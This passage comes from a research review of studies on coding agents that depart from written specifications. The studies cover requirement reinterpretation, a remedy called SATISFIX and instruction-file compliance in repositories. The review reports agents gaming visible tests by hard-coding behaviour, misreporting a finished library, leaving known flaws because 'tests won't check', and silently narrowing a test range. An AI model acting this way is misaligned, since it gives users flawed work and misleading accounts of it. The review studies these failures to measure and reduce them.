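The exact share of errors caused by agents is uncertain. People who checked a sample confirmed 49 of 53 divergences as meaningful, but they confirmed only 33 of 49 labels for the cause, were unsure about 10 and rejected 6. The share attributed to agents also changed when the researchers used a Claude model to assign the causes.

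Repeated runs also suggest gaps in the text. When the same agent tried the same paper again, 25% to 32% of its coefficients differed from the earlier run by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, the threshold the researchers also used to compare agents with the papers. The agent was probably making choices that the description left open, though careless mistakes would have the same effect.

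Even the released code can differ from the paper, in which case an agent that trusts the code won't reproduce the published method. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a paper whose main contribution is a change to how a language model scales its internal signals. The released program converts the name of this option to lower case and then compares it with a name in capitals, so the change never takes effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed this by comparing two versions of the code, fixed it, and confirmed that the model's output changed before starting to train. In another case, the released script used 0.5 for a setting that the paper gives as 0.9, and Muse Spark 1.2 found and fixed the error.

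However, gaps in the text can't explain most of the low scores in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, because the judge marks agents only on claims taken from specific passages in the paper. A passage may still be ambiguous, and 8% of the zero scores involved knowledge from outside the paper. But agents also got stated details wrong. For example, the SAM 2 paper names its image encoder, and the agent used a different one. The text seems to cause more of the errors than a strong agent does when the task is a standard regression with a clear description, but agents working on new methods in long papers also miss or replace a lot that the text makes clear.

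### The same models on materials science

The models could explain much of the contrast, but a study of materials science suggests that the task also matters. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Experts selected 85 claims, most of them about a numerical result, from ten papers and wrote down the steps needed to reproduce each claim. The agents received the claim and the paper, sometimes with code or data, but not the experts' steps.

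Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced the most claims, 53%. Codex with GPT-5.4 reproduced the fewest, 23%, although the two had performed about equally well on the social-science papers. The other three set-ups, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, scored in between.

The agents did worst when they had to rebuild the procedure from the paper with only general tools and public resources. On these claims, every set-up except Opus had a success rate near zero. When the agents also received the custom code, trained models or data that the original work depended on, they succeeded 37% to 71% of the time.

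Work in this field often involves a chain of simulations in specialised software, with choices that experienced researchers make without writing them down. This makes part of the comparison unfair to the agents. A language model graded the agents against the experts' steps, which came from the original authors and may contain details that the paper leaves out. The model's overall scores were within one point of the experts' scores, on a five-point scale, in 80% of a sample of 40 runs.

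The most common problem was an incomplete procedure, which affected 41% to 66% of runs, depending on the set-up. In 19% to 32% of runs, the agent deviated from the required method. Some runs could have both problems. The grader agreed only moderately with experts on these labels. In one run, the agent matched the published number almost exactly but had calculated it on a different subset of the data, so the match did not support the paper's conclusion.

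Huang and colleagues also tested a system that could read the paper and the supplied files but could not run anything. It usually identified the claim and the expected result, but often failed to recover the settings and other details needed to carry out the work. Identifying a procedure's purpose was evidently easier than working out each step precisely enough to run it.

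## Transcript studies: how agents reason their way to a weaker requirement

A finished program can show that an agent left out or replaced a step, but rarely whether the agent overlooked the step, misread it or decided against it. Transcripts help because they record what the agent did and wrote while it worked. With open models such as DeepSeek's, they can also include the reasoning that the model writes before each action. This reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model makes decisions, but it sometimes shows an agent stating a requirement correctly and then convincing itself not to follow it.

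### Specification satisficing

In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (November 2026) define this behaviour by three conditions:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it. It only has to raise this choice as an option.
2. The agent commits to a different choice that it has also considered, and this one does not meet the requirement as stated. It can commit in its reasoning or in its code.
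3. The agent accepts the second choice, because by then it believes something that would make the choice meet the requirement.

The third condition relies on Zave and Jackson's point that a choice meets a requirement only under certain premises. An agent's premises include whatever it has concluded during the task. Wang and Zhang use "reason" for the premises that do not follow from the task description. The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to mean choosing an option because it is good enough.

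The definition excludes several other kinds of failure. An agent that never thinks of the right option has overlooked or misread the requirement, so it fails the first condition. An agent that knows its code falls short and hides this fails the third.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also reports a case of an agent dropping a correct option. It examines 12 programming tasks that no agent solved even though the human fix was simple, and attributes one of the failures to an "abandoned correct fix".

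### How "preserving" came to allow overwriting

Wang and Zhang's main example is a task on cattrs, a Python library that turns loosely organised data into objects with typed fields. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to add a feature for data that is only partly valid. If some fields fail to convert, the library should keep the others and record an error for each failure. The user can then call a method named `refine` with new data. The task description says this method returns a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". (A structured field is one that has already converted successfully.)

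Suppose a record has three fields, a, b and c, that should all be whole numbers. Field a is 1, which is valid, but b and c contain text and fail. The user then supplies 9 for a and 2 for b. According to the description, a should stay 1 and b should become 2.

The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which meets the requirement. But it noticed that c, which gets no new value, would then lose its original error message. To keep that message, which the task does not require, the agent turned to a second design that merges the new data into the whole original input and converts everything again. This design also lets the new data overwrite a.

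| Design | Field a | Field b | Original error for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first idea | 1 | 2 | lost |
| The design it chose | 9 | 2 | kept |
| A third design | 1 | 2 | kept |

In its reasoning, the agent described the merge as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It then decided that "preserving" required only that the structured fields remain in the result, so a field with a new value would still count as preserved. The finished code failed two of the 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

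The agent could have met the requirement without giving up the error message. In another run, it used the third design in the table, which keeps the original input and applies new data only to the failed fields, and passed all 69 tests. In its first attempt, the agent gave up a stated requirement for an unstated preference before looking for a design that satisfied both.

### Four reasons for accepting less

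Wang and Zhang sort agents' reasons for handling a requirement differently into four types. They asked agents to report where they had decided to do so, and counted the reports that fit the definition. The agents used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash and worked on the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. The table illustrates the four types with invented examples based on the complaint-sorting procedure.

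| Reason | What the agent concludes | Example | Reports, Luna | Reports, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something that the choice does satisfy | "One repair" can mean "the same screen of the app" | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases that the requirement covers will not arise | Nobody will describe two faults in one complaint | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | Catching the most obvious duplicates will do | 19 | 32 |
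| Perceived conflict | The requirement clashes with another one, so it can give way | The program must also be fast, so it will compare only complaints from the same day | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | | 90 | 227 |

The most common reason was reinterpretation with Luna and narrowed scope with DeepSeek. A perceived conflict may be real, as in Tang's experiment, where the rules required both a single file and a separate file for styling. The agent then has to drop one of the requirements, and it is at fault only if it doesn't tell the user.

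The reports came from 61 of the 113 tasks with Luna and from 105 with DeepSeek. These numbers do not measure how often agents violate specifications, because the agents made the reports before writing any code and nobody checked whether the finished code met each requirement. Some reports also describe a choice the agent was still unsure about. Two other coding agents labelled the reports, and a researcher settled only the cases where their labels differed.

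The question may also have produced some of the reports. Each agent was asked where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and an agent that had made no such decision might still report one. The benchmark results give some reason for caution about the reports. Without any intervention, Luna solved 47.1% of the 61 tasks in which it reported such a decision and 40.9% of the other 52, so the reports did not identify the tasks it tended to fail.

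### Wrong beliefs about requirements

Another study from autumn 2026, *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* by Wang, Huang and colleagues, analysed the reasoning agents wrote as they worked, without questioning them. It collected 400 transcripts of four open models attempting 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model split the reasoning into 76,537 separate claims about the code or the task, and an agent compared each claim with the task description, the original code and the documentation.

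Claims about what the task requires were the most reliable kind, with 5.5% wrong, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code. There were still about three wrong claims about the requirements per transcript. Two-thirds of the confirmed errors about requirements concerned scope, where the agent understood what was required but applied it to too many or too few cases. This resembles the narrowed scope in Wang and Zhang's list, although here the agent may never have considered the right scope.

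Most wrong claims did not lead to defects in the code, but those about requirements were more likely to do so than the rest. In the 188 failed runs, the researchers linked 182 wrong claims to defects, and 61 of these claims (34%) were about requirements.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags on a web forum for privileged users. It considered whether upper and lower case should matter and wrote "Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". This is close to satisficing, because the agent raised the right question but settled it with a guess that checking the code would have corrected.

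Wang, Huang and colleagues tested whether the wrong claims caused the defects by replaying each failed run up to submission and sending the agent a message correcting one claim. The agent then fixed the linked defect in 89% of the replays. This shows that agents can use such a correction, but it is weaker evidence that the claim caused the defect, because pointing out a mistake could lead an agent to fix it whatever its cause.

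In 61 of the 188 failed runs, the researchers found no wrong claim behind any defect. In one of them, the agent reasoned correctly and listed a function among those to move to a new file, but it deleted the function from the old file and never added it to the new one. Some departures from the specification are slips of this kind, which studying agents' reasons will not explain.

### SATISFIX

Wang and Zhang also built a remedy, SATISFIX, which intervenes once per task, just before the agent starts writing code. By then the agent has usually decided how to handle many of the requirements, but has not yet built anything on those decisions. The timing may matter because an agent may settle on one reading of the task early and never revisit it, and its work can look coherent even if that reading was wrong (Mehta and Datta, 2026, *When Agents Commit Too Soon*).

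SATISFIX works as follows:

1. The agent receives a message that claims to come from the people who maintain the task and may revise its description. The message asks the agent to list any requirements that it has decided it could meet in some other way than the description states, and to give its choice and its reason in each case.
2. A second message tells the agent that the first one did not come from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. It repeats the description and asks the agent to list the alternatives to each reported choice and to plan how to check that choice against the description and the code. The agent should not settle anything yet.
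3. A third message asks the agent to carry out its plan, decide whether to keep or change each choice, and finish the task.

If the agent reports nothing in the first step, SATISFIX only corrects the claim about the maintainers and tells it to carry on.

The first message is meant to let the agent mention a choice without admitting a mistake. A developer who has accepted a design has no reason to report where it differs from the description, but an adviser helping to improve the description does. In the `refine` example, the agent reported that its choice "violates a strict reading" of the requirement, that the wording was ambiguous, and that merging was the "simplest implementation". It then reread the description, concluded that it must not disturb the structured fields, and wrote the version that passed every test.

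The table shows the share of DeepSWE tasks that three models solved, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Without SATISFIX | With SATISFIX |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.25% | 50.22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.32% | 57.08% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.26% | 47.79% |

Scores for the same set-up typically varied by two to four points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain gains of this size in all three models. These models had less room to improve on SWE-bench Pro because they already solved more than 91% of its tasks. With SATISFIX, DeepSeek solved one more task out of 642.

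SATISFIX helped Luna mostly on tasks in which Luna had reported a doubtful choice. Luna solved 55.7% of these with SATISFIX and 47.1% without it. On the other tasks, SATISFIX made little difference (42.3% against 40.9%). But reconsidering many choices at once may be harmful. In the 36 tasks where DeepSeek reconsidered three or more, it solved 44.4% with SATISFIX and 54.2% without it.

None of the five models that Wang and Zhang tested was among the strongest available at the time. OpenAI described Luna as its "fastest and most affordable model" in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Stronger models may settle for a weaker requirement less often, or they may be better at finding reasons to do so.

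### Why ordinary self-review helps so little

Wang and Zhang tried the simpler approach of asking the agent to check its own work, using three published methods with Luna on the same 113 tasks.

| Method | What the agent does | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its work over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| DeCRIM | Checks its work against a list of the requirements | 44.25% | $0.65 |
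| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its work | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its choices, then rechecks them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

Wang and Zhang attribute the weak results to the third condition in their definition. The agent still holds the belief that made its choice seem acceptable, so it can accept the choice again. For example, an agent that has decided "preserving" allows overwriting will mark that requirement as met on a checklist.

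Agents tend to be too confident in finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that a fix written by an agent running the same model was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its fixes worked. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% worked.

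Asking the models to look for bugs instead of judging correctness lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. As with SATISFIX, changing the model's role changed what it reported. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad fixes, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

An agent's attachment to its own reasons can't be the whole explanation, because models also review code poorly when they don't know who wrote it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), Cuadron and Gupta showed correct and incorrect implementations of the same requests to ten models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Overall, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lenient reviewers, including the Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect implementations, while the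 GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

These reviewers had to look for mistakes of any kind in a finished program. SATISFIX gives the agent the much narrower job of reconsidering a few choices it has already named. The narrower job may account for some of SATISFIX's advantage.

### The adviser role and the false message

To find out which part of SATISFIX matters, Wang and Zhang removed parts of it and ran each version once with Luna.

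| Version | Tasks solved, out of 113 |
|---|---|
| Complete SATISFIX | 56 |
| Direct question, without the adviser role | 49 |
| Report only, without the recheck | 54 |
| Request to check the plan for mistakes, in place of both steps | 50 |
| No intervention | 49 |

The entire gain disappeared without the adviser role. Rereading the task description does not explain the gain, because the version that asked for an ordinary check also repeated the description. But each figure comes from a single run, and Luna's score without SATISFIX varied by about three tasks from run to run. The difference of seven tasks is therefore suggestive, but the two tasks lost without the recheck could easily be chance. Counting the choices the agent reports with and without the role would test the explanation more directly.

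The part that seems to matter most also deceives the agent, because the first message does not come from the maintainers and nobody intends to revise the description. Wang and Zhang discuss this in a section on ethics, where they point out that other researchers also give language models fictitious roles and scenarios, and that SATISFIX does not keep up the pretence. The second message explains that the maintainers did not write the first, apologises for presenting it as theirs, and confirms that the task is unchanged.

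This means the agent does not finish the task with a false belief about it. The message may also change how the agent treats later messages, which the researchers say they did not measure. If agents come to expect invented maintainers, they might give less weight to real ones.

Many users could avoid the problem because they wrote the specification themselves and can truthfully say that they might revise it. If an agent reports that it plans to read "one repair" as "the same screen", the user might want to clarify the sentence. Wang and Zhang did not test an honest version, so it is unclear whether it would work as well.

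### How this differs from gaming a test

Coding agents also do less than the user asked when they can see a test and write code mainly to pass it. The clearest demonstration is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of programming tasks altered so that an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the same tendency by comparing an agent's results on visible tests and on hidden tests that combine the same features. Every frontier agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden results was larger for smaller models.

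Tests can distort an agent's work even when they are fair. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a web table component as a reusable library. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked. Eleven did so, and all eleven passed at least 221 tests. But in seven of these, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. Where it was unused, the researchers could disable it without changing the score.

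Half of the agents with access to the tests were told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". Under these instructions, GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in both runs where it used the tests. In another run, it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In yet another, it reported a finished reimplementation but delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

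Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the measure of success, because a correct library would have passed all 222 tests. In both cases, though, the agent can observe a signal. The agent in the `refine` example had no such signal because it could not see the 69 tests. It changed the meaning of a word because that made its preferred design acceptable.

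The boundary is not always sharp, because an agent can also guess what hidden tests will cover. In one transcript collected by Wang, Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was adding a list-handling method to a web browser. It identified that its code would make the method appear in places where it should not, but left the code that way because "tests won't check". The tests did not check this, and the patch passed. This is a narrowed scope in Wang and Zhang's sense, but the agent narrowed it to fit a guess about tests it had not seen.

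A judgement step rarely comes with a test, so `refine` reasoning is probably the greater risk there. If the user does supply a test, such as a few labelled pairs of complaints, the agent may write rules that fit those pairs.

### Vague wording and steps that are hard to code

Vague wording plausibly makes reinterpretation easier. The instruction "Put two complaints in the same group if one repair would resolve both" doesn't define what counts as one repair, so an agent can choose a meaning that is easy to program without openly contradicting it.

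In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by rewriting 1,304 small programming tasks to be ambiguous in four ways, including vagueness. Every model did worse on the ambiguous versions. Models also had trouble locating the ambiguity, and when they repeated an ambiguous task, they often wrote programs that behaved differently.

The lower scores are only partly due to mistakes by the models. In one example, the original task is to return the product of the odd digits only, but the vague version is worded as "the product of the digits". A model that multiplies all the digits follows the most natural reading and still gets the wrong answer. The experiment also covers single functions rather than agents' work on whole projects, and it varies how clear a requirement is, not how hard it is to code.

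Agents can also reinterpret instructions that contain no vague words. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), Claude Code and Codex had to test a program on simulated signals with a signal-to-noise ratio "in [7,50]". Claude Code raised the minimum from 7 to 8 because 8 was the program's detection threshold, and did not mention the change. The program then detected every signal. The researchers consider the instruction ambiguous, but Codex used the full range, and its signals between 7 and 8 showed that the program misses some of the weakest ones.

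Wang and Zhang did not vary how hard the requirements were to turn into code, so their results can't show whether difficulty makes satisficing more common. Difficulty was not the main problem in the `refine` example, since the correct version was a small change that the same agent could write. Ease still played a part, because the agent listed "simplest implementation" among its reasons. When a step requires judgement, the simple option is usually much further from what the specification requires, so agents may be more tempted to choose it.

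Difficulty could also cause a failure that the definition does not cover, in which an agent understands a requirement but is wrong about what its code achieves. Ivanov and colleagues judge that their agent understood the policy on American vendors but coded it incorrectly. This was not satisficing unless the agent also thought of a correct method, such as checking each vendor's country.

The transcripts that Wang, Huang and colleagues analysed suggest that such errors are common. Agents were wrong in 14.7% of their claims that a particular mechanism would do what the task needed, nearly three times the rate for claims about the requirements. In one run, the agent had to detect when a database server was unreachable. It searched the error message for "connection refused" and concluded that "the string check is sufficient". But when the server timed out, the error message was worded differently,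 so the check missed the failure.

An agent could go wrong in the same way with the complaint procedure. It might read "one repair would resolve both" as the author meant it, consider no alternative, and believe that shared words will identify such complaints. The first message of SATISFIX would probably not reveal this error, because an agent that believes its code meets the specification has no difference to report.

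## Repository studies: instruction files compared with agents' commits

In experiments and most transcript studies, researchers choose the agents' tasks. Public repositories show what agents did in real projects, because many contain both an instruction file and a history of commits (saved sets of changes). Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, linked 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories and checked whether the commits followed the instructions.

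Most of these instructions are single rules, such as how to name a method, rather than steps in a procedure. The study also measures only instructions that a simple script can check, so it leaves out much of what is hard to put into code.

### From instructions to scripts

Voria and colleagues took instruction files from *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files, and commits from AIDev, a dataset of changes that agents made to public projects. They matched each commit with the version of the instruction file active at the time. They used only commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex that had strong signs of an agent being the author, such as a dedicated bot account. AIDev covers data up to 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), so the agents are much older than those in use now.

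The researchers then worked in four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, listed the instructions in each file. It marked whether each one was explicit (stated directly), actionable (asking for a concrete behaviour) and observable (checkable by a fairly simple program that looks at the changed files).
2. For each instruction that met all three criteria, another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote ten candidate scripts. It also wrote ten pairs of invented commits, each with one commit that follows the instruction and one that breaks it.
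3. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of the ten pairs and if another script agreed with it on at least 60% of the pairs it passed.
4. The accepted script checked every commit that touched a file of a relevant type.

An instruction to write method names in camelCase (as in `sendInvoice`) can pass all four steps, because a script can read the method names in the changed files. An instruction to run the linter, a program that looks for style errors and likely mistakes, is clear, but it drops out at the first step because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran the linter.

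| Stage | Instructions left | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Received an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Had at least one commit to check | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The share of observable instructions is probably too high. One of the researchers reviewed 84 of the files by hand and found that the model had marked too many instructions as observable; only 27.7% of the genuine instructions in this sample met all three criteria. Some instructions that leave no trace in the files may therefore have received a script, which must have checked something else.

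### Mostly always or never

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions (54.4%) in every relevant commit and 766 (37.3%) in none, leaving only 171 (8.3%) in between. The paper gives no examples of instructions that agents always followed or never followed, so it is hard to tell what distinguishes the two groups.

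The split is partly due to instructions having few relevant commits. Half had three or fewer, and the 540 with exactly one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. But of the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still had a rate of 0% or 100%.

The table shows six of the categories. "Development process" covers matters such as how to name branches or format commit messages.

| Category | Instructions measured | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
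|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

When the researchers leave out instructions with few commits, only the difference between implementation details and testing remains statistically significant. The low figures for architecture and development process are based on too few instructions to be reliable.

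Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code holds up in the stricter analysis, but its lead over Codex does not. The comparison also doesn't account for the content of each agent's instruction files, so Copilot may have had easier instructions.

### Instructions that no script can check

The study provides little evidence about judgement steps because it excludes almost all of them before measuring compliance. For example, "Put two complaints in the same group if one repair would resolve both" is explicit and actionable, but no simple script can check whether a program does this. The study would either exclude the instruction or use a script that checks something easier, such as whether the code contains a function with "group" in its name.

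A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project has 100 explicit and actionable instructions, and 47 of them receive a script, in line with the study's rate of about 47%. If agents follow those 47 at a rate of 60%, close to the measured average, and the other 53 at a rate of *x*, the true overall rate is 0.47 × 60% + 0.53 × *x*.

| Invented rate for the 53 unchecked instructions | True overall rate | Rate the study would report |
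|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 49% | 60% |
| 20% | 39% | 60% |

With no assumption about the unchecked instructions, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 81%.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026), a study of a GPT-4o chatbot that helped people think about their careers, suggests that the lower rows are realistic. The chatbot followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but mostly ignored rules about its manner. It was told not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. It was also supposed to challenge them gently, but almost never did. The model was old and wrote no code. The researchers could measure whether it followed the rules about manner only by having people and carefully tested language models read the conversations.

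The closest evidence on coding agents comes from *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). The researchers gave four agents real tasks from projects with rules for AI contributions, then judged from the transcripts whether the agents complied. One kind of rule requires the agent to run certain checks before submitting its work, much like the instruction "run the linter".

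| Model | Ran a required check, rule left where the project keeps it | Ran a required check, rule quoted in AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% |

Each figure comes from only 25 or 26 runs, and an agent counted as compliant if it ran any one of the required checks. Quoting the rule made almost no difference, so these agents probably ran or skipped the checks out of habit. A study of commits would not show whether an agent ran them. Compliance with the unchecked instructions may therefore be high or low depending on the model, and it can't be inferred from compliance with the instructions that scripts can check.

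There is also some evidence against a large selection effect. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether projects followed rules more often after developers added or changed them. They, too, kept only rules that a simple script could check, which left 160. They then tested 30 of the excluded rules, and compliance rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 23 for the main group. But this compares improvements rather than levels of compliance, and the researchers had already removed 167 changes in categories that leave nothing to check in the files, such as rules for the AI's behavior in conversation.

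Some selection happens earlier, when developers decide what to write down. In a survey by Cai and colleagues, developers rated system architecture as the most important subject for rules, but it accounts for only 2.7% of the 7,310 rules the researchers collected. The researchers suggest that broad design ideas are harder to turn into short instructions than formatting or workflow rules. If so, instruction files already contain less hard-to-formalise guidance than developers would like.

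### Scripts that check the wrong thing

The scripts that Voria and colleagues used are often wrong, even for instructions that a script can check. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71%) correctly implemented the instruction. These errors are unsurprising because a small model wrote both the scripts and their tests, and a script could fail eight of its ten tests and still be accepted. The researchers had first tried requiring scripts to agree exactly, but almost none did.

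The model's most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. If an instruction file illustrated a naming convention with one file name, its script might require that exact name. This is a departure from a written instruction, and it happened with short rules that the researchers had selected because they were easy to check. But the model had to answer in a single response and could not run or revise its scripts, so this is weak evidence of what a full coding agent would do.

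Such a script is too strict and makes compliance look lower than it is. Other scripts are too lenient. About 62% of the accepted scripts report compliance for a commit that touches no relevant file, because they look for violations and find none. The researchers tried to exclude such commits but filtered only by file type, so a script about the format of database files in Python would still run on a commit that changes an unrelated Python file. It is unclear which kind of error affects the average more.

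Faulty scripts could also exaggerate the split between instructions that agents always follow and those they never follow. A script that accepts only one particular file name will probably fail every commit, and a script that can't detect violations will pass every commit. Both results look like consistent behaviour by the agent. The split remains when the researchers require more commits per instruction, but this doesn't rule out faulty scripts, because they give the same result however many commits they check.

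### Compliance by chance

A commit can also comply with an instruction that didn't influence the agent. If the file asks for camelCase in a language where nearly everyone uses it, the agent would probably have used it anyway. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe what an agent would have done without the instruction.

Cai and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They compared up to five commits before a rule change with up to five after it, and average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Commits therefore satisfied the rules about half the time before the rules were added or reworded. Much of the 59.8% figure may be due to such chance agreement, although the two studies cover different rules and Cai and colleagues did not limit theirs to agents' commits. The rules may not account for the whole rise, either. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit that changed the rule,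 perhaps because developers often write down a rule while bringing the code into line with it.

A controlled benchmark can better distinguish between agents following a rule and agents doing what they would have done without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. They marked which rules go against agents' default behavior, where possible by running tasks without the rule. Every model did worse on these rules than on all rules together, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. About half of the verdicts concerned these rules, so the average gap between them and the remaining rules must be about twice as large, or roughly 12 points.

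The strongest model in that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, still followed 78.6% of the rules that oppose its defaults. Chance agreement therefore probably inflates measured compliance but doesn't explain most of it, at least for models from 2026. A study limited to scripts can also miss a lot, since fixed checks alone settled only 13.3% of the benchmark's verdicts and a language model helped to judge the rest.

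Commits may also look better than the agent's work because developers can correct or reject code before committing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of developers' complaints, cites research in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into final commits.

### Rules that the code already broke

When a commit does not match an instruction, the code may already have conflicted with that instruction before the agent touched it. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 instruction files with the code of the 3,346 projects those files describe. They looked at two kinds of statement about a program's architecture. Path claims name a folder or file, and dependency rules specify which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries.

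The path claims were mostly accurate. About 5% of 41,090 claims pointed to something the researchers' program could not find, but after checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimate that only 2.2% were real errors. Even rare errors can mislead an agent. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents acted on an outdated instruction in two of three cases.

Dependency rules were much less accurate. Of 184 rules that the researchers could check, at least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them. For 26 of the 33, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. The true number is probably higher, because a review of 40 rules that had seemed intact found violations of five.

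| Rule, shortened | Violations when written | Violations in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "io only depends on core" | 0 | 0 |
| "Do not import encoding/json in business code" | 107 | 107 |
| "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it" | 132 | 74 |

The third rule describes the program the team wants, and many of the other broken rules probably do the same. The team is removing MUI, a library of ready-made buttons, menus and similar parts, but the code still uses it. Most instruction files don't label such rules as goals.

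This can distort Voria and colleagues' results, because their scripts receive each changed file whole, without a list of the lines that changed. Suppose an agent fixes a typing error in a file that already imports encoding/json. A script that checks for this import would count the commit as a violation, although the agent did not add the import. If every relevant commit touches such a file, the instruction would be counted among those that agents never follow. This could explain some of the 37.3%, but probably not most of it, since only 40 of the 2,053 measured instructions concern architecture. Other kinds of rule may also conflict with older code, but Ghimire and Damian did not check them.

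Turning a dependency rule into an exact check was difficult even with a strong model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a formal version of each rule, listing the folders it covers and what they must not use. The checker at first flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, but for 15 of them, the formal version did not match the original sentence or left out an exception that the project had stated. Only 176 of the 357 sentences that contained a dependency rule could be checked against the code.

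Ghimire and Damian also counted only the violations that each commit added, which is fairer to the agents. Of 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent, 5 (0.29%) broke a dependency rule that applied to the files they changed. Of 5,752 other commits, 9 (0.16%) did. These rates are far lower than the non-compliance that Voria and colleagues report, but most commits have no reason to add a forbidden import, so they would comply even if the agent ignored the rule. With only 14 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits, roughly seven times as many as they had.

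## Session studies: how often developers see their instructions ignored

A session is one conversation between a developer and an agent. Its log records the developer's messages, the agent's replies and often the commands the agent ran, while commits show only the code that the project kept. Researchers have used session logs to count how often agents' work goes wrong, and their results range from half of all turns to under 2% of sessions. The figures differ mainly because the studies count different things. Most of the figures also depend on the developer's reaction, so they leave out departures from instructions that the developer didn't notice.

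### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, first published in May 2026, covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. In some sessions the agent worked inside a code editor, and in others it ran on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks. All the developers had chosen to make their logs public.

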